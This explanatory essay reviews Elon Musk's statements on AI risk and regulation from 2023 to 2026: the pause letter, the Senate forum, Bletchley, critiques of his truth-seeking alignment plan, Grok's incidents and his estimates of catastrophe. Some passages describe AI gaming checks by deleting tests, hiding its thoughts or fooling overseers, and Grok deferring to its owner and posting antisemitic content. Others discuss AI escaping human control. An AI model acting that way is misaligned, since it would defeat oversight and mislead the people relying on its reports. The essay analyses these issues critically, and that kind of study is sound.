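# Elon Musk on AI risk and regulation since 2023

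## What did Musk call for in 2023, from the pause letter to Bletchley?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has belonged to SpaceX since 2026. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) traces his public warnings about AI to a 2014 speech at MIT. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, with Sam Altman and others. According to Time (2026), he feared that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. In July 2017 he told US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", whereas car accidents and faulty drugs harm only some people, and he asked them to regulate AI before disaster struck. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. Time attributes the founding of xAI to a dispute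 over who would control OpenAI.

The danger Musk described to the governors is what researchers call existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its own future. The worry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. When Musk talks about demons, and later about genies, he means a very capable system that nobody has aligned.

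### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, addressed an open letter to every AI lab. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading frontier model, was about a week old. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

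Research on smaller systems and sales of existing systems could continue. During the six months, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system built to them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a criminal court's standard that nobody in 2023 knew how to meet for a large neural network. The signatories also wanted lasting institutions: new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, acknowledged that these measures would take longer than six months. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" had no definition, it also suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run.

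Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who like Musk had AI companies, also signed.

The institute's staff, not Musk, wrote the letter, in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. But Musk had closer ties to the institute than most signatories. He had given it $10 million for safety research in 2015, and Reuters reported in March 2023, citing the European Union's transparency register, that the Musk Foundation was its main funder.

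Many people who shared the letter's concerns thought a pause would fail. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to speak about AI's dangers, objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw a collective action problem in which each lab might prefer that all of them stop, but none gains by stopping alone. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable". *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) collects these replies. The institute answered the China objection by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, which is also relevant to the dispute over Musk's motives.

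No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he said this while criticising the letter and did not present it as compliance. Google told developers in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and released the model in December.

### xAI and the question of motive

Musk signed the letter as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter" and did not list X.AI Corporation. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a Nevada business filing names him as a director of that company and gives its founding date as 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The filing came to light in mid-April. By then the press had also reported an order for about 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. According to TechPowerUp's *Elon Musk AI-Powered Empire Expands Again, X.AI Startup Incorporated in Nevada* (2023),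 insiders expected most of the chips to go to a chatbot for Twitter and perhaps some to X.AI, and Musk had already hired researchers from Google's DeepMind. Silicon Republic relayed a Financial Times report that he was talking to SpaceX and Tesla investors about funding the venture.

Musk presented xAI to the public on 12 July, ten weeks before a six-month pause starting on 22 March would have ended. The company's stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe", which Musk also offers as a theory of safety. Its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety.

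Nevada's incorporation date for xAI shows that Musk formed the company before he signed the pause letter, though the order is sometimes reversed. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, places his signing shortly before xAI's incorporation.

Critics cited these dates to accuse Musk of wanting his rivals to stop while he caught up. The terms of the letter would have suited that plan. A ceiling at GPT-4 would have restricted only the few labs that had already reached it, while a newcomer with no model could have hired staff, bought chips and trained up to that level without breaking the letter's terms. His feelings about OpenAI also fit the accusation. In May 2023 he told CNBC that he had been "a huge idiot", referring to his departure before the company took off.

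How much would he have gained, though? At most six months. xAI gave its first Grok model to a group of testers in early November, more than seven months after the letter, and on xAI's own published tests that model still trailed GPT-4. A pause would have narrowed the gap without closing it. (The same result means that xAI, whatever else one thinks of it, did not train past the ceiling Musk had endorsed.)

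At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 16 June, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," but that he had wanted to state "for the record" that there should be one. If that is true, it weakens the catch-up theory, because he would have had little reason to plan around a pause he didn't expect. The explanation was also convenient for him, since the press had discovered X.AI two months earlier. It also means his signature carries less weight as a policy proposal, because by his own account he endorsed a government moratorium as a gesture.

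Musk played down the letter further under oath. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed it. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other names on it. The question served OpenAI's argument, reported by Fortune (2026), that the lawsuit itself was a way to bolster xAI. The jury dismissed Musk's suit in May 2026, but the case was about whether Altman had "stolen" a nonprofit, so the verdict did not settle the dispute over the letter.

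Musk already had an AI company on paper when he asked other companies to stop, and he did not tell the letter's readers about it. The dates don't show why he signed. Someone who wanted OpenAI to stall would have incorporated in March and signed two weeks later, but so would someone who feared the race, expected to lose the argument for stopping it, and wanted a say in how it went. A public promise to stay out if the others stopped would have distinguished these motives, but Musk attached none to his signature. He had been saying much the same thing about AI since 2014, nine years before xAI existed, so he cannot have invented the fear to benefit the company. Fear and rivalry may both have given him reason to sign.

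### The closed Senate forum

Musk next addressed a large audience on 13 September 2023, when the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, brought more than 60 US senators together with some twenty technology and civil-society leaders, including Altman, Pichai, Bill Gates and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice before a group discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien's *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). Senators could not question the executives directly, a rule that Elizabeth Warren attacked in front of reporters, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023).

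The session was closed to press and public, so what is known of Musk's remarks comes from participants. An unnamed person in the room gave Bloomberg the fullest account, reported in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). By this account, Musk spoke off the cuff and told the senators that AI could do great good but could also endanger civilisation, and that they should worry less about self-driving cars than about "deeper AI". He described data centres large enough to be seen from space, housing a level of intelligence hard to comprehend, and said he had raised the subject with senior officials in China. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wrote down one phrase from his remarks, "civilizational risk", and later showed the notebook page to two reporters, according to Teslarati, citing NBC News. Other attendees told the Associated Press that it was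 Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who brought up existential risk.

These accounts agree on the theme, but most of the details come from one anonymous witness. Edgerton says "deeper AI" apparently refers to deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn from data. That is probably wrong, since Tesla's driving software also runs on deep learning. The same witness says Musk spoke of "super intelligence", which better fits a contrast between a narrow system that steers a car and a general one that outthinks people. That distinction is reasonable, but it also puts Tesla's product in the category that needs no attention from senators.

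The evidence is firmer for what Musk said on the record outside the room. *Elon Musk warns of ‘civilisational risk’ posed by AI* (Sankaran, 2023) cites NBC for his remark to reporters that "The question is really one of civilizational risk." He wanted government to be "proactive rather than reactive", and he reportedly called for an AI agency modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Aviation Administration. *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk* (Edgerton and Wasson, 2023) reports him saying more generally that where something is a potential danger to the public, "you want to have some oversight".

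Musk compared the moment to the 1960s, when carmakers fought seatbelts "even though data was very clear that they were saving lives". The comparison works better as a warning about industry lobbying than as an argument for AI rules, because legislators had crash statistics for seatbelts but have no statistics on civilisational collapse. Musk seems to have recognised the difference, since he went on to describe a slow process. In Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023), he rules out "jumping into the deep end and making rules". He describes a group first forming to understand the situation, then officials proposing rules and industry objecting, until they eventually reach "a sort of consensus".

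The March letter called for governments to stop the labs if they did not soon stop themselves. By September, Musk was describing ordinary American rule-making, which takes years, even though he thought the technology was advancing faster than anyone could keep up with. In the remarks that reporters recorded, he backed no particular bill, although Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed one to create a federal body that would license high-risk systems.

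Schumer asked the meeting for a show of hands on whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and "every single person" said yes, according to the remarks that Senate Democrats published. The question was so broad that any other result was very unlikely. IBM's Arvind Krishna raised his hand with the rest, but he told the same meeting that he opposed licences.

### Bletchley and the conversation with Sunak

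Seven weeks later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Musk attended, and he also had a public conversation with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Press coverage often conflates the two events. The intergovernmental summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI. The conversation took place after the summit, at Lancaster House in London, as LBC reported in *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay*. It lasted 40 minutes, according to Stacey (2023) in *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host*. Nothing Musk said there bound a government or a company, and nobody challenged it. A New Statesman reporter, who watched from the back rows where the organisers had put the press, called it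 a "fawning, softball interview" and noted that journalists could not ask questions.

Musk's conversation with Sunak is still the best record of what he wanted that year, because Skeptic has a full transcript. Sunak first asked why anyone should worry about AI, and Musk likened it to a genie that grants every wish, adding that such stories usually "don't end well". When Sunak asked what governments should do, Musk said they have a role "when public safety is at risk". He thought most software didn't need to be inspected before release, because if an app crashes on a phone, "it's not a massive catastrophe". But he thought digital superintelligence could endanger the public and so should be regulated like rockets, cars and satellite communications, where he deals with regulators all the time. He put his disagreement with their rules at "probably less than one percent". Musk agreed with people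 in Silicon Valley who had never met a regulator and feared that oversight would be annoying, but he still wanted it, because "if you look at any sports game, there's always a referee".

Musk had also used the word "referee" in Washington. The comparison suits the incentive problem, since players who would each foul if they could get away with it are all better off with a referee. But a referee needs rules set before the match and fouls that people can see, and in November 2023 frontier AI had little of either. Musk himself raised the second difficulty while discussing open-source models, when he called a neural network "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". People can't read such a file to find out what it will do, so they have to run it and test it. Sunak reported that companies and governments had just agreed that governments should, ideally, test models before release.

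Then Sunak asked whether governments could build the expertise fast enough. Musk doubted it. He said AI was growing in capability "by at least five-fold, perhaps ten-fold per year", without naming a measure, and that government "isn't used to moving at that speed". Musk, who had signed the call for a moratorium in March, said that even with no firm regulations and no power of enforcement, "simply having insight and being able to highlight concerns to the public" would be very powerful. Sunak replied, "Well, hopefully we can do better than that."

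Musk and Sunak agreed on China. Critics had attacked Sunak for inviting Beijing, but Musk called the invitation "essential". He said the objection he heard most often to any AI rule was that China would ignore it and "jump into the lead". If it did, safety rules elsewhere would achieve nothing, so he considered the exercise "pointless" without Chinese participation. Hinton had used the same argument against the pause. Musk accepted it but said China was willing to take part, because he had made AI safety his main subject with its leaders earlier that year and they "took it seriously". His case therefore depended on China's willingness, and the evidence for that was his own private meetings and China's signature on a communiqué with no enforcement behind it. These show that China was willing to talk, but not whether it would hold back a model it wanted.

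Musk was less sure about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He thought they lagged closed models by six to twelve months, a large gap if capability grows fivefold in a year, but still expected them to approach human-level intelligence. "I don't quite know what to do about it," he said. Open models complicate his proposal for a referee, who could monitor a handful of companies far more easily than everyone with a copy of a model.

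On jobs, Sunak gave the usual economist's reply, that technology creates new work as it destroys old. Musk thought AI would break that pattern because, for the first time, something would be "smarter than the smartest human". He made headlines by saying, "There will come a point where no job is needed." People could still work for personal satisfaction, he said, but AI would be able to do everything. He gave no date. He predicted a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, but did not say who would pay it or what would make them. The pause letter he signed in March had demanded well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic disruption AI would cause. With Sunak, he treated abundance as something that would arrive by itself and the question of how people would "find meaning in life" as the open problem.

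Musk's overall tone was hopeful. He said AI would on balance be "a force for good", though the probability of its going bad was "not zero percent". He later gave a more definite figure. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) quotes him as calling AI "the most destructive force in history", but the transcript reads "disruptive", and he was talking about the labour market.

The week also brought a criticism Musk had faced since the pause letter, that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* describes tension at the summit between people focused on existential risk and people worried about discrimination and misinformation. GZERO Media reports that critics were dismayed by the time and energy going to long-term threats, and judges that President Biden's executive order on AI did more than the declaration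 to address immediate ones. At the Senate forum, Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited, had tried to bring the discussion back to harms already occurring.

The criticism applies more directly to Musk's position than to the letter, which at least mentioned propaganda and job losses. His test for oversight was public safety, and his example of harmless software was an app that crashes. A hiring program that marks down applicants because of their race does harm while working normally, and he did not say whether his test would cover it. Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind the pause letter, thought the quarrel was a mistake for his own side. In remarks quoted by GZERO Media, he argued that people who fear loss of control should back the critics of present-day harms and win them over as partners in getting the first safety standards adopted.

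## Why does Musk think a truth-seeking AI would be safe?

In an interview with the host Tucker Carlson, which Fox News broadcast on 17 April 2023, Musk said he would start "TruthGPT", an AI that "tries to understand the nature of the universe". He thought "this might be the best path to safety", because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans when "we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He also complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", as Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reports, and he has made both points together ever since.

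The name TruthGPT didn't last, and on 14 July 2023 Musk and xAI's founding team introduced the company in a live audio discussion on Twitter. He said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and added, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably not as interesting. xAI's summary of the event, reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI* (2023), comes close to defining truth-seeking as the goal of minimising the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is actually true. Musk preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because then "you have to ask whose morality", and he called the plan "the best thing I can come up with". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an early and detailed critique.

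Musk defended the idea at greatest length in February 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. A second interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked nearly all the questions about alignment.

### The argument from curiosity

Across these three occasions, Musk's case for what he calls a maximally truth-seeking AI has four steps:

1. An AI whose purpose is to understand the universe must seek the truth, because "you can't understand the universe if you're delusional".
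2. It will be curious about everything in the universe, including where humanity is heading.
3. Humanity is more interesting than its absence. Mars, by comparison, has "a bunch of rocks".
4. So the AI will keep humanity and want to see it grow.

Musk is right that a deluded machine won't discover new physics. But accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so an AI's interest in truth reveals little about what it wants. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people mostly value truths because they allow predictions, which help people get what they already wanted. An AI that wanted to cover the Earth in paperclips would need to understand metallurgy very well. Patel made the same objection by pointing out that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered real physics, and one would still not want them to become ever more powerful.

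Musk replied that a scientist stuck in such a system need not believe in it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but released him after about two weeks without a trial. The example supports Patel's point more than Musk's, because von Braun knew his physics and dreamed of the moon, and he still built the V-2 missile for Hitler. When Patel pressed him, Musk said, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," and that trying was better than not trying. That is a fair reason to make truth-seeking one aim among several, but it is a much weaker claim than that truth-seeking would protect us.

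The argument also assumes that somebody can give an AI this purpose. Alexander thinks nobody can do so reliably. Companies shape their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Its training might have given it the goal of complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which an empty solar system would satisfy. Or the goal might be complexity as information theory measures it, by how hard something is to predict or compress, and random noise scores higher on that measure than any human being.

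Musk's 2023 definition has a similar gap. An AI can reduce the error between its beliefs and the world by improving its beliefs or by making the world simpler. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) applies this to the question of where humanity will go, which is supposed to give the AI a reason to keep people alive. He writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that this question "is easiest answered if the answer is 'nowhere.'"

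On the third step, Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. "But we're more interesting than rocks," Musk said. That is the wrong comparison, because the AI could turn the same matter and energy into many things besides rocks. Musk's better answer was that "you need not just scale, but also scope." He argued that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots, all alike, and would destroy the information humanity carries, including how it might evolve.

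The argument has some merit, because an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave Earth alone and give up very little energy. Earlier in the interview Musk put the Earth's share of the Sun's energy at about half a billionth. Even a slight preference for keeping people might save them. But it isn't clear why curiosity would produce that preference. Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million varieties of robot, and Mowshowitz asked why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make its robots different from one another. An AI could also preserve the information about people without keeping them alive. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence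 with current methods, write in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths.

Even if a curious AI kept humans alive, it might not treat them well. Alexander argues that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely does the flies any good. The AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in flourishing once it understood it, much as scientists who had built colonies of happy rats went back to less pleasant experiments. Musk prefers a gentler comparison. He had already said in the Carlson interview that humans could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to (UnHerd, 2023), and in 2026 he added that people have set up protected zones for them. Chimpanzees are still endangered, though,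 and the protected ones live where humans allow them to. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans.

Musk now relied on the AI's values rather than its curiosity. He said that an AI "with the right values" would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would emphasise this to Grok: "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." He also described himself as "very pro-human". Mowshowitz called the "daddy" line "profoundly unserious". Even if it was a joke, Musk's plan has changed, because if he has to add concern for humans separately, he is choosing values for a machine. He then faces the question of whose morality to use, which he hoped to avoid in 2023.

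Musk gave a more practical reply when Patel raised reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel agreed that nobody can fool physics, but said an AI could still "fool our ability to tell what it did with reality". An engine may work and also do something its designers never asked for. Musk answered that humans already fool one another constantly, which is true but doesn't help anyone catch an AI doing it.

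When asked about xAI's technical approach, Musk described "debuggers", tools that trace an error or attempted deception inside a model, to single neurons if necessary, and find the stage of training that caused it. He praised the AI company Anthropic's work on this. Debuggers are his best answer because they don't depend on the AI finding humans interesting. But he gave no results from xAI, and Mowshowitz suspects he would use such tools in training to penalise bad thoughts, which could teach a model to hide them.

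### The lesson of "2001"

Musk's second argument is that making an AI lie could make it dangerous. His example is HAL, the spaceship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of the crew. By Musk's account, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith but not to let them know what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead. He takes the lesson to be "don't make the AI lie". He had given the same reading in a Milken Institute interview, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview*. Musk thinks training a model to be politically correct means making it say things it doesn't believe, which he told Patel could "make it go insane and do terrible things".

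Mowshowitz reads the same plot as a story about a machine that followed its orders literally instead of doing what its makers wanted. He treats the secrecy as incidental, since a badly worded order to save oxygen could just as easily have led HAL to kill the crew. Musk's reading has some support from Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the film. In Clarke's sequel *2010*, HAL's designer blames the order to conceal the mission's purpose, though a novel is weak evidence about how neural networks behave.

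The advice is good even without the film. If a company trains its model to say things the model has reason to think false, nobody can rely on its reports about its own work, and honest reports would help with the cheating that worried Patel. But honesty doesn't ensure good aims, since an AI could plan to get rid of us and be honest about it. Political correctness is a poor example of the danger, because a chatbot can decline a question or answer tactfully without saying anything false.

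In 2023 Musk also objected that moral training could backfire, which he called the "Waluigi" problem after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. Teaching a model to be good would also teach it exactly what the opposite is, and a small push might then flip it. Alexander saw little evidence for this. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it praise Hitler. Musk's own chatbot, Grok, did praise Hitler two years later. Alexander added that if such flips did happen, they could just as easily turn a curious AI into one that preferred boring moon rocks to people.

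### What "safe" means without control

In the 2026 interview, Musk said that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that the human share of intelligence would eventually fall below 1 percent. When Patel asked who would be in charge then, Musk said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He said people could only try to give the AI the right values and make sure that humans were "along for the ride".

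The future Musk now hopes for is itself an existential catastrophe, since existential risk covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Talking to Carlson in 2023, according to UnHerd, he still treated it as an open question whether humanity would "control its destiny". By 2026 he expected that it would not, and "safe" had come to mean that AI would be more powerful than humans but would aim for them to survive and, with luck, prosper. His model for a good outcome was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machines run a society of comfortable humans. He said he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, because "the important thing is consciousness", and he would think it good if intelligence spread into the future, "ideally" with humans included.

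Mowshowitz credits Musk for saying plainly that humans would lose control. That concession also gives Musk a reply to Alexander, who had argued for an AI that follows orders because its owner can tell it to be curious and then say "Stop!" if it starts vivisecting people. If no order can bind a vastly superior mind, that safeguard eventually fails. But people would also lose the chance to correct mistakes, so Musk would have to get the AI's values right beforehand, and he has no demonstrated method for doing so. His debuggers would help only while people could still change the model.

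Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody has to accept Musk's situation, because governments could agree to ban superintelligence. Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause AI development if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

### Grok's record

xAI has tried to put truth-seeking into practice with its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each user's message) included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for the instruction, and the company removed it, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

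On 14 May another edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts, stop staff from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

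In the February and May edits, someone at Musk's company told a supposedly truth-seeking machine to hide something or promote a particular view. These instructions look a lot like HAL's orders, but they are failures of management and don't show whether a curious superintelligence would spare humanity.

A worse incident followed in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that antisemitic posts invoking Hitler followed. Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts that xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. xAI then tested which instructions were responsible and, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon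 Willison (2025), named those telling Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. It said these had made Grok "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to keep users engaged.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the episode as confirmation that "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." xAI's explanation partly supports them, because it suggests that Grok's values were shallow enough for a few sentences to switch off. Musk's own remarks make it harder to blame only bad instructions, which xAI could rewrite. He first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Then, in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at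 the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model before any prompt. He promised that the next model would be much better. Yudkowsky and Soares, who understood the plan as removing contaminating material from the training data, doubted that this would make a model care about truth.

A quieter failure that month is more informative about the theory. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it wrote a long comparison with a table. The Decoder reported that users also found it consulting Musk's views on abortion and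 immigration.

Willison found nothing in the system prompt about Musk's opinions. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation, conceded that this behavior was wrong for a truth-seeking AI, and added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis".

xAI wanted a truth-seeking model, but Grok sometimes deferred to its owner, which nobody at the company had asked for as far as outsiders can tell. This is a small, harmless example of the gap Alexander described between the goal a developer wants and the goal a model learns. He also said the problem was no worse for xAI than for its rivals, so it counts against Musk's confidence in his mission statement more than against his company in particular. Grok's failures don't show whether a superintelligence would find humans worth keeping, because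 no chatbot has had that choice.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

People have to build and use the debuggers Musk described. In the same month as the interview, Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced that he was leaving. Six of the twelve founders had by then left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Mowshowitz thought this less alarming than it sounds, because the founders had been far from equal, but he wrote that the few people who had done xAI's public-facing safety work had all left.

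Anonymous former employees told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI" and that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In June 2026 an engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The organisation chart that Musk himself posted showed no safety team.

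If the remark about censorship is accurate, it fits Musk's theory. Someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous when people make it hold back will distrust a department whose work includes doing that. But the theory leaves out harms that have little to do with truth. Users made sexual images of real women, and even children, with Grok and spread them on X. A person who requests such a picture knows it is fake, so an AI that aims only to get the facts right has no particular reason to refuse.

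When Mowshowitz posted the former employees' remarks, Musk replied that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". He contrasted this with a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders", and said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams yet made the safest car and rocket. Mowshowitz answered that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX a flight safety team, and that sharing responsibility doesn't remove the need for people whose main job is safety. Another problem with the comparison is that engineers make cars and rockets safer by studying crashes and improving the next model. If an AI is too intelligent for humans to control, as Musk expects, they might not get the chance to build another after a failure.

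## How likely does Musk think catastrophe is, and why does he keep building?

Musk usually puts the chance that advanced AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. In a video that circulated on X in March 2024, he said AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 10 or 20 percent (Benzinga, 2024). He gave the same range that October at an investment summit in Riyadh, while xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

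Musk gave figures in two more interviews in early 2025. Sportskeeda quotes what he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February. In March, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* reports his answer, and Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* adds what he said about the alternative.

In July 2026 The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he still believed the 10 to 20 percent figure. A summary published with the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says that he does. In the transcript itself the figure is hers, and he says only that the risk is "not zero". His latest estimate, from September 2026, comes from Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

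| Date and setting | Figure and outcome | Time span | The good outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, video and post on X | About 10 or 20 percent that AI ends humanity | None given | "more likely" than a terrible one | Benzinga |
| October 2024, Riyadh | "10% to 20%, that it goes bad" | None given | "most likely going to be great" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| February 2025, Joe Rogan | "Only 20% chance of annihilation" | None given | 80 percent likely | Sportskeeda |
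| March 2025, Ted Cruz | Killer robots annihilate humanity: "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | "five to ten years" | 80 percent chance of "extreme prosperity for all" | The Spectator; Creepy Catalog |
| July 2026, The Economist | No figure; risk from AI and robots is "not zero" | None given | "incredible abundance for all" is most likely | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| September 2026, post on X | Roughly one in ten that AI causes human extinction (a paraphrase) | None reported | None reported | Legum |

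### What the figures leave open

The outcomes in the table are different events. Annihilation means that everyone dies, while "goes bad" could also include a world in which people live on in misery. Musk conflated the two when he spoke to Rogan. He said the future would be "either super awesome or super bad" and assigned the full 20 percent chance of a bad outcome to annihilation. But his example of a possible bad outcome was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone, a tyranny that most people would presumably survive.

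Musk thinks a third event, loss of control, is probable. When Minton Beddoes asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said it was "unlikely" and compared people to chimpanzees. If that counts as catastrophe, his forecast puts the risk above 50 percent. His 10 to 20 percent makes sense only as the chance that an AI beyond human control then treats people terribly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or loss of control, but still lists Musk's "around 20%" beside other people's numbers as if everyone had answered the same question.

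Only Musk's answer to Cruz has a time span, and it is loose enough to cover very different levels of danger. If the risk were spread evenly over the years, 10 percent over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, while 20 percent over five years would be more than 4 percent a year. A 20 percent risk with no end date could mean almost any annual rate.

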